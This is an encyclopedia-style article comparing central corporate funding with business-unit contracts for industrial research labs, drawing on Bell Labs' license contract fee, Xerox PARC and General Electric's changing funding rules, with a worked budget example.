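# Central corporate funding versus business-unit contracts for industrial research labs

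## What a central research lab is and who can pay for it

A central research lab serves a whole company and reports to its head office, not to any one of the businesses that make and sell its products. General Electric opened the oldest in the United States in 1900, according to Physics Today (2009). Bell Labs, IBM's Watson Research Center and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) later became famous examples. A central lab has few products of its own to sell, so it depends on money from elsewhere in the company or from outside. Head office can collect money from all the businesses and give it to the lab, or the lab can sell research to the businesses one project at a time. Many companies have done both, in turn or at once. The choice matters because whoever pays usually gets some say in what the scientists work on.

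### Research, development and business units

The standard definitions of research and development (R&D) come from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook for statistical agencies. It defines R&D as "creative and systematic work" that adds to the stock of knowledge and finds new applications for it. Basic research seeks understanding, with no particular use in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a practical goal. Development uses existing knowledge to make a new or better product or process. A chemist who asks why some plastics conduct electricity is doing basic research. Looking for a plastic that would work in a battery is applied research, and getting the battery to survive a thousand charges is development. According to the manual, these are not steps in a fixed sequence, since development can raise basic questions and a basic result can lead straight to a product.

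Companies spent $722 billion on R&D in the United States in 2023, of which 79% went to development, 15% to applied research and 6% to basic research, according to *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, a bulletin from NCSES, the US government's statistics office for science. Of that total, $635 billion was the companies' own money and $32 billion came from the federal government. The $635 billion figure does not separate spending by head offices from spending by individual business units, so evidence on that split has to come from interviews, company histories and much smaller surveys.

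A business unit is a part of a company that sells its own products and is responsible for its own profit. Older sources often call it a division. A company that makes both jet engines and light bulbs would probably run them as two business units, each with its own factories, sales staff and accounts. Head office appoints their managers and decides how much of their earnings to keep. Development tends to happen inside the business units, close to the product. The central lab does work that several units might use, or that no existing unit could use yet. O'Reilly's *Corporate Research Laboratory and Corporate Business Development Group*, an extract from a handbook on product development, describes the lab's traditional mission as high-risk exploratory research with a large possible benefit to the corporation.

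### Five routes for the money

When a lab is funded as **corporate overhead**, head office pays for it out of its own budget, much as it pays for lawyers and accountants. The research director normally chooses the projects, within any direction set by the chief executive or the board. Only head office can stop the work. A business unit usually has to get top management's attention before the lab will take up its problem.

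Under a **corporate assessment**, head office takes a levy from every business unit, often a fixed share of revenue, and spends it on the lab. Managers often call this a corporate "tax". *History of Physicists in Industry* (Anderson and Butler, 2008), a study of 15 companies for the American Institute of Physics, lists it separately from overhead, but the two work in nearly the same way. In both, the lab's director picks the projects, head office can stop them, and the business units arguably pay, since overhead also comes out of their earnings. Under an assessment, though, each unit's manager can see and resent the cost of the lab as a line in the accounts.

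Under a **business-unit contract**, one business unit agrees to pay for a stated piece of research. The unit chooses from what the lab offers or asks for something else, and it can decline to renew. Anderson and Butler describe the business units as the lab's customers. They found that such contracts shifted research towards immediate product needs, and sometimes towards "fire fighting" when something had gone wrong in a unit's operations.

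In a **joint programme**, the lab and a business unit plan, staff or pay for the work together. IBM has run the best-documented version since the 1970s, when its product businesses grew impatient with supporting research that brought them no immediate benefit. Frederich and Andrews explain in *Innovation* that each product business put part of its budget into a programme with IBM Research, which matched it dollar for dollar. The businesses got extra people at half price, and their own employees worked in the research labs and sometimes directed projects there. Researchers also moved their offices to factory sites, and when a product failed a quality check, the company could call in the researcher who had helped design it. Either partner can end such a programme, and with one-for-one matching, each dollar a business withdraws reduces the programme's funding by two dollars.

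Under a **government contract**, an outside agency pays, sets the problem or approves the lab's proposal, and can end the contract. The company can choose not to bid. A manager at Agilent, the instrument maker that Hewlett-Packard spun off in 1999, told Anderson and Butler that the company kept government money below 10% of its research revenue. In the 1990s, 3M used government money for projects too risky to pay for alone, often splitting the cost equally with an agency, but later decided that most of them had not paid off. Corning's managers complained about conditions on intellectual property, record-keeping and how much profit the company could make from the results. They became more interested in government money when the company's telecom sales collapsed after 2000.

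Labs usually combine several sources of funding. According to a 2003 article cited in the O'Reilly extract, most companies raised the share of lab funding focused on business units from 30–50% to as much as 70–80% in the late 1990s. Procter & Gamble went from a central organisation to a fully decentralised one by 2000, then settled on a hybrid with 60% of the activity in the businesses and 40% at corporate level, according to a manager's account in the Innovation Research Interchange's *Community Forum*.

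### One lab under two budgets

An invented company has four business units, $10 billion in revenue and a central lab that costs $100 million a year. In the first arrangement, head office funds the whole lab by charging each unit 1% of its revenue. In the second, head office funds 25% of the lab's budget with a 0.25% levy, and the lab earns the other 75% from contracts.

| Business unit | Revenue | First arrangement: 1% levy | Second arrangement: 0.25% levy | Second arrangement: contracts | Second arrangement: total |
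|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Engines | 4,000 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Appliances | 3,000 | 30 | 7.5 | 20 | 27.5 |
| Lighting | 2,000 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Instruments | 1,000 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Lighting pays $20 million either way. Suppose its manager thinks the lab's work is useless to her.

Under the 1% levy, the head of Lighting can complain to head office, ignore the lab's work, or lobby for a lower rate, but she cannot keep the money. To save even $2 million, she needs head office to cut the rate to 0.9% for every unit, which would cost the lab $10 million. Her resentment may also have little to do with the quality of the research. A levy on revenue takes a larger share of profit from units with thin margins, so the loudest complaints will probably come from them. If Lighting earns $100 million before the levy, it loses a fifth of its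 profit, compared with a twentieth for Instruments if that unit earns $200 million on half the sales.

In the second arrangement, the manager can let her contracts lapse. She still owes the $5 million levy, but she keeps $15 million and the lab loses 15% of its income. The lab's director then has to find another buyer, ask head office to fill the gap or let people go. Often the manager would only need to offer to renew if the lab drops a study of new lamp materials that might pay off in ten years and works on a fault in this year's lamps instead. General Electric's rule, from 1986, required business units to contribute but let them decide how the money was spent, so a unit could redirect its share but not keep it.

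If Lighting put in $7.5 million and head office matched it, she would save $7.5 million by leaving but lose $15 million worth of research. She would be less tempted to leave, provided she wants at least some of the research.

The two budgets also behave differently in a bad year. If the company's revenue falls by 20%, the 1% levy brings in $80 million, and the lab shrinks although nobody has judged its work. Something like this happened at Lucent, the equipment maker that took over Bell Labs in 1996. One of its R&D managers told the interviewers that staff had not realised at first that their budget was a percentage of revenue, and that the budget shrank each year along with the company.

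Business-unit contracts might be a steadier source of funding than a central budget. An executive at the packaging company Crown Holdings argued in the Innovation Research Interchange forum that a central budget is a visible target when a company needs large savings, while a lab with several paying businesses has something like a diversified portfolio. This seems right when one unit is in trouble and the others are not. In a general recession, all the unit managers may look for savings at the same time, and research that pays off in ten years is easy to postpone.

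### Who pays, who decides and where the lab sits

People often use "centralised" to describe three things about a lab: where its money comes from, who has budget authority (the power to decide what the money is spent on) and whom its director reports to. These three tend to go together, but they don't have to.

The source of the money is the least informative of the three because, apart from outside contracts and borrowing, it all ultimately comes from the business units' customers. Arora, Belenzon and Rios (2011), in *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations*, point out that a tax on the business units in effect finances central R&D. Central funding and business-unit contracts differ in whether a unit's manager can attach conditions to the money before it reaches the lab.

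One party can pay for research while another chooses it. Defence contractors, for example, choose their own "independent" R&D projects, and the US Department of Defense reimburses them for some or all of the cost, about $4–5 billion a year in total. *Defense Science and Technology*, a review by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the department did not know how these projects fitted its technology goals. The auditors counted 38% of the projects as aligned with the department's priorities.

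The unit a lab belongs to, the organisations that fund it and the person who directs its work can all be different, as they were at Honeywell. When Anderson and Butler studied Honeywell's research lab, it formally belonged to the company's aerospace business but got a large part of its money from government agencies. Its director decided which agencies to approach, as long as he could see some eventual payoff for Honeywell. Before 2002, head office had provided central funding, but it took advice from the business units on where to invest it. At Kodak, all research reported to business units by 1992, yet head office still paid for a tenth of it in 2003, and the business units had set up their labs inside the old central research building.

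Arora and colleagues treat where a company's research is located as logically distinct from how it is organised. A company can spread its scientists over ten sites and still run them all from head office.

These distinctions affect how far one can compare the statistical studies. Arora and colleagues call R&D decentralised when business-unit managers decide which projects to fund. Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019), in *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation*, note that earlier writers used the reporting line, but they themselves measure budget authority by the share of the R&D budget that headquarters provides. That is probably a fair approximation for most firms, but it may overstate how much headquarters decided at a firm like Honeywell before 2002, where headquarters paid but took advice from the units.

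Their data come from a survey of large R&D-intensive companies between 1991 and 2000. Of 96 firms, about a quarter never changed the split, and two-thirds moved it by less than 15 percentage points from one year to the next. Seven switched completely from one arrangement to the other.

### The American Institute of Physics study

Much of what outsiders know about money inside these labs comes from the study by Anderson and Butler. The American Institute of Physics, a federation of scientific societies, ran it from 2003 to 2007 and published the report in October 2008. The institute's purpose was partly archival, to learn what records industrial physicists keep and how many survive.

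The researchers hand-picked 15 of the 27 companies that employed the majority of America's industrial physicists, aiming for a range of industries, products and forms of ownership. They were 3M, Agilent, Corning, Eastman Kodak, Exxon Mobil, Ford, General Atomics, General Electric, Honeywell, IBM, Lockheed Martin, Lucent's Bell Labs, Raytheon, Texas Instruments and Xerox. Raytheon replaced Boeing, which refused to take part. Agilent replaced Hewlett-Packard, so the study covers little about Hewlett-Packard's own labs after the two companies separated.

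At each company, the team visited the central lab or its closest equivalent and interviewed at least two R&D managers and three senior scientists, along with librarians and records staff. The team interviewed more than 130 people in total, according to Physics Today. The median scientist had finished a doctorate in 1978, and most had spent the bulk of their careers in industry, so they could describe how the rules had changed over that time.

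The study's reliance on interviews is also its main weakness, because it depends on what people remembered, in some cases about budgets from forty years earlier. Its archival half found that the records needed to check those memories are often scattered or lost. People disagreed even about current figures. When Anderson and Butler asked how much of the Honeywell lab's money came from the government, one senior scientist said 70%, another said 50% and a manager said 40%. It seems wise to trust the interviews on who could say no to whom, but to treat their percentages as rough.

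The interviewees were mostly scientists and research managers who still worked for these companies. They included no heads of business units, who paid the levies and signed the contracts, and few researchers who had left when the rules changed. The business-unit heads might have described the years before the rules changed much less favorably.

The team over-selected companies with central labs because those labs had traditionally done the more advanced research. The study is therefore useful for understanding how such labs work, but a poor guide to how common any arrangement is. It may also exaggerate how fast things change. Anderson and Butler call the organisation of industrial R&D volatile, but head office's share of the budget did not change in more than half of the yearly observations that Argyres and colleagues collected.

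## Labs paid for by head office: Bell Labs and early Xerox PARC

Bell Labs left a better financial record than most company labs because telephone regulators spent half a century arguing about who should pay for it. AT&T, the parent of the Bell System telephone companies, created the lab in 1925 and owned it jointly with Western Electric, its manufacturing company. AT&T also controlled the operating companies that provided local telephone service, such as Illinois Bell and, in California, Pacific Telephone. According to the Justice Department, these companies served about 82% of the telephones in the United States at the end of 1973. The operating companies were in effect AT&T's business units, and each paid it a **license contract fee** for central services, including research at Bell Labs.

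### From the telephone bill to the lab

Local operating companies such as Illinois Bell collected customers' monthly bills and sent AT&T a fixed percentage of their revenue. AT&T spent part of this money on its own departments, which gave the operating companies engineering, legal and financial help. It used another part to pay Bell Labs for research and systems engineering, which meant planning how the equipment in a telephone network fits together. In return, the operating companies had rights to the results and to all of AT&T's patents, as Judge Mercure explained in a later court opinion.

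The cost to each subscriber was small. In 1920 the Illinois regulator found that the fee came to about $2.10 a year for each Chicago telephone, or at most 18 cents on a monthly bill, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Smith v. Illinois Bell Telephone* (1930). The regulator thought $1.13 a year was a fair rent for the telephone itself, which AT&T still owned. That left less than a dollar a year for research, engineering and everything else.

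The case reached the Court because Illinois had ordered Illinois Bell to cut some of its Chicago rates, and the company argued that the cut would deprive it of a fair return. The fee to AT&T was one of the company's costs, so the judges had to consider whether it was reasonable. They saw no reason to doubt that AT&T's services were valuable, but they sent the case back for findings on what the services cost AT&T and how much of that cost belonged to Illinois Bell, neither of which could be determined from a fee set as a percentage of revenue.

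According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 42529* (1949), the arrangement began in 1880 and was based on a percentage of revenue from 1902. The commission attributed the later reductions to pressure from regulators and courts.

| From | Fee as a share of revenue | Change in the terms |
|---|---:|---|
| 1902 | 4½% | AT&T starts charging a percentage, which includes rent for telephones |
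| January 1926 | 4% | |
| End of 1927 | 2% | AT&T sells the telephones to the operating companies |
| January 1929 | 1½% | |
| October 1948 | 1% | |
| October 1974 | No fixed rate | Each company pays a share of AT&T's costs, plus a return on its investment |

The table makes the drop in research money look larger than it was. The biggest cut came when AT&T stopped collecting rent. Illinois Bell estimated that about $1.0 million of the $1.7 million it paid for Chicago in 1923 was for services, or roughly 2.6% of revenue. The charge for services therefore fell from about 2.6% to 1% of revenue over 25 years, while revenue grew. Pacific's fee for California rose from $1.2 million in 1937 to $2.8 million in 1946 with no change in the rate.

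Despite its name, the license contract was a corporate assessment, because Pacific could not decline to renew it as a business unit can with a real contract. In April 1948 the California Public Utilities Commission told Pacific to negotiate a much lower fee. AT&T refused Pacific's request, saying its costs already exceeded what Pacific paid. AT&T owned about 88% of Pacific's shares and could, under the contract, more than double the rate on four months' notice without Pacific's consent. Pacific's managers denied that AT&T dictated to them and called the contract fair. The commission concluded that Pacific exercised no independent judgement in the matter and that the contract was really a requirement imposed by AT&T. AT&T lowered the rate to 1% that October, but only after the commission had ordered Pacific to show why it should not stop paying altogether.

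### Two payers inside one lab

Western Electric paid for a different part of Bell Labs' work. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979) describes the split in detail, drawing on two years of work by the regulator's accountants. Western Electric's part, "specific development and design", took up about 45% of the lab's effort and covered projects with an identified product and a planned completion date. Western Electric could recover the money in the price of its equipment. The operating companies bought most of their equipment from it, so telephone subscribers ended up paying for much of this work too.

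AT&T used the license contract fee for "research and fundamental development", which cost it $218 million in the year to April 1976. Pacific's share was about $20 million. The work included basic physics and mathematics, applied research on lasers and radio, systems engineering, and inspectors who could stop Western Electric from shipping faulty equipment. It also included routine help for telephone companies. A Pacific manager listed studies of how to get water out of underground cables, how to measure telephone fraud, and when to repair a buried cable.

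The scientists who made Bell Labs famous were a small part of the lab. In his history *Memories*, Noll (2015), a former Bell Labs engineer, puts about 6% of the staff in the formal Research Area, though the colleague who wrote the foreword says 10%. The lab had some 14,000 employees in 1965, so Noll's figure implies fewer than a thousand people. Research took a larger share of the budget, about 12%, because some development departments also did research. In the mid-1960s the Bell System spent about 2.8% of its revenue on research and development, and about 0.3% on research alone.

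In practice, it was hard to separate the work AT&T paid for from the work Western Electric paid for. AT&T funded a project called "Fundamental Development of Magnetic Devices", while Western Electric funded "Development and Design of Magnetic Devices", and people in the same departments worked on both. Lloyd Humphrey, one of the regulator's accountants, thought the distinction was arbitrary because research flowed continuously into products, and Western Electric took over the bill once someone had shown that an idea would work. Kenneth McKay, an executive vice president of Bell Labs, replied that research did not supply a blueprint for development, and that it continued whether or not it led to a product.

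The division of research costs mattered to Western Electric's competitors, who had to include their own research costs in their prices while telephone subscribers paid for some of Western Electric's research. Two parties representing such competitors found a project on office switchboards that had cost about $7 million over two years, all of it charged to the license contract fee. The commission read the file and agreed that the work was mainly for Western Electric's own switchboards. Central funding seems to have led the lab to serve one business unit at the expense of the others, the problem it is supposed to prevent, because the units that paid had no way to object.

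Humphrey also complained that the operating companies funded the research but did not have the final say over the budget.

### Why the money was steady

A regulated telephone company did not set its own prices. The regulator worked out how much revenue the company needed and approved rates that would bring it in:

allowed revenue = operating expenses + (rate of return × value of the company's property)

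*Toward an Analysis of Telephone License Contracts and Measured Rates* (Buckalew, Czamanski and McDermott, 1979), a report for Maryland's regulator, explains that the rate of return had to be high enough to attract investors. The license contract fee counted as an operating expense.

Suppose an operating company has $200 million of property, an allowed return of 8% and $84 million of expenses before the fee it pays AT&T. It needs $100 million of revenue to cover those expenses and earn its $16 million return. If the fee is 1% of revenue, its revenue *R* has to satisfy *R* = 100 + 0.01*R*, which gives about $101 million. Subscribers pay the extra $1 million, AT&T receives it, and the operating company still earns $16 million. Telephone subscribers generally had no other local company to switch to. In an unregulated company, spending another $1 million on research usually lowers profit by the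 same amount until the research brings in money, if it ever does.

Under the formula, the fee rose whenever a regulator raised telephone rates, whatever the reason. Three temporary rate increases in California after the war added about $330,000 a year to Pacific's fee, and the commission found no matching increase in AT&T's services.

Pacific's share of Bell Labs' research bill rose every year from 1965 to 1975, from $6.5 million to $19.2 million, even though the period included two recessions. Inflation accounts for a good part of the rise. The share was an assessment on revenue, so it stayed steady only if revenue did, and phone revenue is steady in a recession because people keep their telephones.

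Recovery of research costs was never guaranteed, though, because a regulator could exclude any part of the fee it considered unreasonable. In the 1979 case, Humphrey wanted to exclude $154 million of the $218 million research bill because he considered it product development. The California Public Utilities Commission thought this went too far, since he had counted almost any improvement to the network as a product. It decided that basic and applied research were about as likely to improve the network as to help Western Electric sell equipment, and it allowed half of their cost in telephone rates.

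The ruling did not directly reduce Bell Labs' funding. The commission had no power to stop Pacific from paying AT&T, and it said the payments would continue at the same level unless AT&T chose to reduce them. Pacific's shareholders would bear the excluded half, and by then AT&T owned about 90% of the shares. If many more states had done the same, AT&T would have been paying for a large part of the research out of its own profits and might have examined the lab's budget more critically.

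Regulators also had trouble seeing what the fee paid for. In October 1974, AT&T replaced the 1% rate with a charge based on costs, a principle the Supreme Court had pointed towards in 1930. Pacific's total payment rose by 57% in 1975, but its share of the research bill rose by only 14%. Most of the increase evidently came from AT&T's other departments, such as marketing and legal services. By the time of the California study, only about 40% of the fee went to Bell Labs. In Maryland, Buckalew and colleagues found that the local Bell company had submitted no cost data to support the fee and had not explained how it divided the total among its telephone services.

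### Long research, slow adoption

Morris Tanenbaum, an AT&T vice president, told the California regulator that much of the research would stop if the operating companies did not fund it together. He said no single company could afford it, and a manufacturer would not want to pay for work that went so far beyond its products. He was defending his employer's fee, but his argument was sound. If Illinois Bell had paid for a study of how rain affects microwave radio, every other operating company would have had the same benefit for free, so each would have had a reason to wait for another to pay.

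McKay's best example was the laser. Bell Labs wanted to send telephone calls through glass fibres, but the lasers available in the mid-1970s failed after about 10,000 hours on average. Researchers paid from the license contract fee developed a way to watch the lasers age and traced the failures to elements that migrated within the crystal. Others then designed a structure that avoided the problem and lasted a million hours. The Bell System needed ten million for widespread use, so the researchers continued working on it. An operating company that had to lay a cable the following year would have had little reason to commission this research.

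The transistor came out of a similar detour. In 1946 the physicist John Bardeen looked into why a semiconductor amplifier did not work and suspected that electrons trapped on the surface were blocking the electric field. *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Riordan, 2010) recounts that the lab then encouraged Bardeen and Walter Brattain to study the surface itself. More than a year passed before they made the discovery that led to the transistor. Riordan points out that research at Bell Labs had to be on topics that might help AT&T's communications business, though the scientists could choose their own approach. Some scientists whom Anderson and Butler interviewed remembered almost no constraint. One, who arrived in the 1960s, called it an ivory tower where the company funded your research and told you to do what you wanted. Both accounts could be true, since almost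 any question in solid-state physics might have helped a telephone company eventually.

Despite the steady money, AT&T often delayed using what its lab invented, according to Orville Butler, the historian on the American Institute of Physics study. The 1927 sale of the telephones suggests one reason. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* reports that the operating companies paid $38.2 million, $14.4 million more than the telephones' value in AT&T's books. Nearly all of the telephones were incompatible with the new standard model that AT&T had already put into production. Having just bought old telephones, the operating companies had good reason to resist new ones. A regulated company earns a return on the property it has installed, and its customers cannot leave for a rival with better equipment, so it can usually delay replacing that property.

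The distance between researchers and factories was another obstacle, and Bell Labs could reduce it without changing who paid for the research. Riordan describes how Mervin Kelly, the lab's president, stationed groups of its engineers in Western Electric plants, including the semiconductor device plant in Allentown, Pennsylvania.

### After the breakup

The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture* (1984), the department wanted to break up the company so that it could not use revenue from its monopoly services to subsidise advanced services in competitive markets. Western Electric's competitors were making much the same complaint about the license contract in California.

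On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local operating companies, whose license contract fees had been the source of Bell Labs' research money. Seven new regional companies took over local service and set up their own lab, Bell Communications Research, which they owned equally. AT&T kept the long-distance business, Western Electric and the rest of Bell Labs. From then on it had to pay for research from what it could earn in competition with companies such as MCI, which sold long-distance calls without supporting a comparable lab.

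A few years after the breakup, the National Science Foundation asked Noll to measure its effects on research. He combined the figures for the separated companies and compared staff, budgets and patents before and after. He concluded that funding and staffing for research and development had held up well, though he thought there were good reasons to worry about the future.

The scientists noticed that the company's expectations of them had changed. AT&T reorganised into business units in 1989. One person Anderson and Butler interviewed remembered hearing in the monopoly days that there was "no customer" for research, whereas later every researcher was supposed to have one. A Bell Labs manager estimated that about 80% of the lab's research in the 1990s had nothing to do with AT&T's business. She said that in the 1980s the company had dealt with relevance mainly by putting "AT&T" in front of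 the lab's name, and that managers did not feel they had to know what the research was doing for the company until the 1990s.

A Bell Labs physicist recalled an AT&T vice president explaining the problem at a two-day meeting in Princeton in 1995. Under the monopoly, an engineer who doubled the number of calls a wire could carry saved AT&T the cost of new wires and poles. Once AT&T had competitors, they used the same inventions, and the industry ended up with far more capacity than it could sell, which drove prices down. In the physicist's telling, every technical advance that Bell Labs published had become a cost to AT&T. This is one person's memory of a speech made at least eight years earlier, and it probably overstates the lab's part in the fall in prices. But it does explain why AT&T might have lost interest in research that was as good as ever, since the spillovers that had once gone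 mostly to other Bell System companies now went to rivals.

In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent, which took the Bell Laboratories name, while AT&T created a separate lab for itself. Physical scientists at Bell Labs were excited at first because their work was suddenly relevant to a company that made devices. But their budget was a percentage of revenue, so it shrank as Lucent did. AT&T had used the same kind of rule for most of the century, and it served Bell Labs well while the revenue came from telephone bills. It worked badly at Lucent, which sold equipment to telephone companies that could postpone their orders.

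Even so, the central budget continued to protect some long-range work. A Lucent manager told Anderson and Butler that the product units would say, "This is our money. You should be doing base stations." The manager thought that a company needed some people thinking 15 years ahead to survive, and that those people could not do fundamental work if they had to sell it to the product units.

### Xerox PARC

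Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Head office paid for it, largely from copier profits. Xerox was not a public utility and did not have to justify its research costs to a price regulator, so the public record of PARC's early budgets is much thinner than the one for Bell Labs.

As usual under central funding, the copier and computer businesses had little formal say in what PARC did. Anderson and Butler explain that inventions in such labs went up to head office for review before they came down to a business that might sell them, a process that could be slow and unreliable.

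PARC's best-known difficulty was of this kind. Its researchers created a graphical interface for computers in the 1970s, but Xerox failed to take advantage of it, while Apple did. Anderson and Butler summarise an explanation by John Seely Brown, a former director of PARC, and his co-author Paul Duguid. Brown and Duguid argue that scientists and engineers in the same company belong to different communities, each with so much unspoken knowledge that ideas pass more easily to scientists elsewhere than to engineers in the same company. They also criticise Xerox for giving some groups the right to look for new knowledge and expecting the others to follow routine. A business unit that had paid for the work would probably have wanted something for its money, and a contract might have helped with the second problem by giving the unit a part in the search, but it would not by itself have taught the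 engineers what the scientists knew.

Outside contracts became important to PARC much later, after Xerox turned it into a separate subsidiary in 2002.

### Was it the monopoly or the assessment?

A monopoly funded Bell Labs, and something close to one funded early PARC. Perhaps any lab with that kind of money would have thrived, whether it came from head office or from business units. Riordan makes this case for Bell Labs and extends it to General Electric and IBM, which also dominated important markets. Many of the people Anderson and Butler interviewed agreed. A Xerox manager suggested that the company could set up PARC partly because of its monopoly position in the late 1960s and early 1970s. A physicist at Kodak and a manager at Corning, which had a near-monopoly in television picture tubes, said similar things about their own labs.

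The size of AT&T's profit is the weaker part of this explanation. In its last year before the breakup, AT&T earned $5.75 billion on revenue of $69.8 billion, according to American Heritage. Plenty of companies with competitors can match that margin of about 8%. If research still took 0.3% of revenue, as it did in the mid-1960s, it cost around $210 million, or less than 4% of the profit, which a company could afford without a monopoly.

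AT&T's monopoly gave it a reason to spend the money. It could recover much of the cost from subscribers, and it kept most of the benefit because hardly anyone else could use a better telephone switch. Regulation may have given it another reason. A former Bell Labs scientist told Anderson and Butler that if AT&T made too much profit, "they could always burn it away in Bell Laboratories." He was probably exaggerating, but the incentive was real. A company that earns more than its allowed return can expect the regulator to cut its rates, so extra research may cost its shareholders very little. This regulatory incentive cannot explain PARC, since nobody capped what Xerox earned on copiers.

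The aerospace industry is evidence against the view that long-range research depends on monopoly. Researchers at Lockheed Martin blamed the decline of basic research there on a lack of competition. One of them said that in the mid-1980s there were about fifty aerospace companies, and new ideas helped them win government contracts. After the mergers of the 1990s, there were often only two bidders, each knew about as much as the other, and spending profits on basic research no longer gave either an advantage. Aerospace is unusual because one customer dominates the market and pays for most of the research. But the example suggests that companies fund research when they expect to gain from it, with or without a monopoly.

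The history of Bell Labs offers a rough test of whether the assessment protected scientists independently of the monopoly. After 1984 the monopoly was gone, but head office still paid for research, first at AT&T and then at Lucent. Managers nevertheless began to ask what each piece of research was worth to the business. That should not have happened if the assessment alone had protected the scientists, so it counts in favour of the monopoly explanation.

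Before 1984, AT&T's monopoly supported two kinds of work in the same building. Western Electric paid for products with deadlines, and the license contract fee funded research that could run for decades. AT&T and Western Electric sorted the projects by type before deciding who should pay, so comparing the two groups cannot show what would have happened to a project under a different payer.

The assessment probably mattered mainly because it determined who could refuse to pay for research. Monopoly revenue could instead have gone to lower telephone rates, higher dividends or more product development. Pacific might have preferred any of these to a study of electrons on the surface of a crystal, but AT&T did not have to ask it. The same power let AT&T charge Pacific for Western Electric's switchboards.

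## General Electric: one lab under three funding rules

The Bell System lost its local telephone monopoly and its license contract fee on the same day, so the effects of the two losses are hard to separate. General Electric's central lab, near Schenectady in upstate New York, allows a cleaner comparison. The company was highly profitable in the 1980s when it changed the source of the lab's funding, and the amount did not collapse.

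| Period | Where the lab's money came from | Who chose the projects |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1946 | About 75% from business units, which could refuse; the rest from head office | The lab, or the unit that paid |
| From 1946 | An assessment on every business unit, covering roughly 65–80% | The lab's director |
| From 1986 | About 25% from head office, for overhead only; project money from business units, which had to contribute | The business units |
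| From 2001 | About 50–60% from business units; the rest from head office and government | Head office for some long projects, business units for many others |

### Before and after the 1946 assessment

The lab had depended on the business units once before. The company historian George Wise, in *Science at General Electric* (1984), describes how the engineer Laurence Hawkins asked the departments for money every year. Lighting and X-ray had gained so much from the lab's earlier work that they usually paid without conditions. Other departments paid only for particular projects, and some paid nothing.

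If the lab invented something a department had not paid for, it could sell the invention to that department at a price that recovered the lab's costs. Nobody outside the lab could check those costs, and the lab often padded them with the cost of old projects, which it called "dead horses". In the 1930s one of its engineers, John Payne, designed a silent wall switch that made contact through a tilting vial of mercury. The manager of the Small Apparatus Department thought the price was too high and told one of his own engineers to reinvent the switch. That engineer failed, and a couple of years later the department bought Payne's design.

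C. Guy Suits, a physicist who had helped Payne with the switch, became the lab's director in 1945 and decided that this had to stop. The following year he and GE's president, Charles E. Wilson, began charging each business a fraction of a percent of its sales. Every business paid the same rate at first. Those that used little technology soon complained, and head office gave each business its own rate, based partly on how much it depended on technology.

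Wise estimates that the assessment covered about two-thirds of the lab's spending, with the rest coming from contracts with the businesses and outside agencies. Anderson and Butler put the assessment's share at 75–80% for the years before the rule changed, and a researcher who arrived in the 1960s remembered about 90%. The director and his staff spent most of the assessment money on fields broadly related to GE's products. They kept a small share for businesses that needed attention and another for exploratory work not aimed at any particular business.

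The lab grew from 630 people in 1945 to 950 in 1951 and took up subjects such as superconductivity and nuclear fusion. Henry Hurwitz, a physicist recruited from Los Alamos, recalled that Bell Labs expected its scientists to support the communications industry, while GE hired him to do high-energy physics. In 1954 GE researchers invented the first reproducible process for making diamond. In 1960 their colleague Ivar Giaever discovered superconductive tunnelling, for which he shared a Nobel Prize.

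The assessment probably helped, but the war had also changed what the lab could do. By March 1946 Suits had hired 60 scientists, 20 of them from the atomic bomb project, and the federal government was beginning to pay for large programmes. The lab had also done famous science when business units supplied most of its money. Irving Langmuir won his Nobel Prize for surface chemistry in that period, and his work on films one molecule thick came partly from a request for a better lubricant for meter bearings. Head office's quarter of the budget may have paid for the most adventurous work, but Lighting and X-ray were giving money without conditions, so business-unit money did not always come with a short deadline.

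### Why Robb changed the rule

By the early 1980s, the lab's results were irrelevant to the business units about half the time. The researcher who arrived in the 1960s said that his first manager spent thirty years at the lab and never visited a business unit.

Walter Robb, who took over the lab in 1986 (1987 according to the National Academies' *Walter L. Robb*, a tribute by a former colleague), had worked on both sides of this divide. According to the tribute, he joined the lab in 1956 as a chemical engineer and developed a silicone film that let oxygen and carbon dioxide through. He demonstrated the film by keeping a hamster alive in a submerged box, which put him on the cover of *Life* magazine. GE decided not to make an artificial lung from the film and licensed it to other companies, which did.

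Robb later ran several GE businesses, and in 1973 he took charge of its struggling X-ray business in Milwaukee. A British company, EMI, had just introduced a computerised scanner that could show tumours in the brain. Robb's staff recommended that GE build a similar machine that took two minutes per scan. He asked what the central lab had recommended and learned that nobody had contacted it. Two weeks after he called the lab's director, the lab proposed a scanner that could image the whole body and would take five seconds per scan. The design needed at least 300 detectors, each two millimetres wide, and Robb wanted a prototype in 18 months. GE showed the machine in Chicago in 1975, and it sold very well.

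This happened while the assessment was in force, so central funding did not prevent researchers from working to a business's deadline. But the project began only because the head of the business happened to have worked at the lab. His staff had planned a major product without consulting the researchers their business was helping to fund.

Jack Welch became GE's chief executive in 1981 and set out to make the company more competitive. By 1986 many business units argued that the lab did nothing for them while the assessment reduced their profits. They also had plenty of research and development of their own, so their managers could easily see the central lab as an unnecessary expense. Dickinson reported in *GE's Walter Robb* that Robb, a year into his job, directed 2,000 people but controlled only 10% of GE's $1.2 billion R&D budget.

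Robb feared that the units would press head office to close the lab, so he gave them control over its projects. He told Dickinson that he was concerned about the decline in the country's research effort, so he does not seem to have made the change because he thought companies were doing too much research.

### Units must pay, but may choose

Before Robb's rule, the director could distribute 75–80% of the lab's research money as he saw fit. Under the rule, head office paid about 25% of the lab's costs, all of it for overhead, and researchers had to get all their project money from the business units.

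The business units could not cut their contribution to zero, but they could choose which projects it funded. Before 1946, Small Apparatus could save money by refusing to pay for the mercury switch and trying to copy it. Robb's rule removed much of that temptation, because a manager who turned down one project still had to pay for another. He therefore had reason to choose the project that would help his business most.

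The rule protected the lab's total budget better than it protected any particular kind of research. If every unit had asked for help with this year's products, the lab could have lost all of its long-range work without losing any funding. The units were obliged to spend the money, but none of them had to spend it on a researcher whose field didn't interest them.

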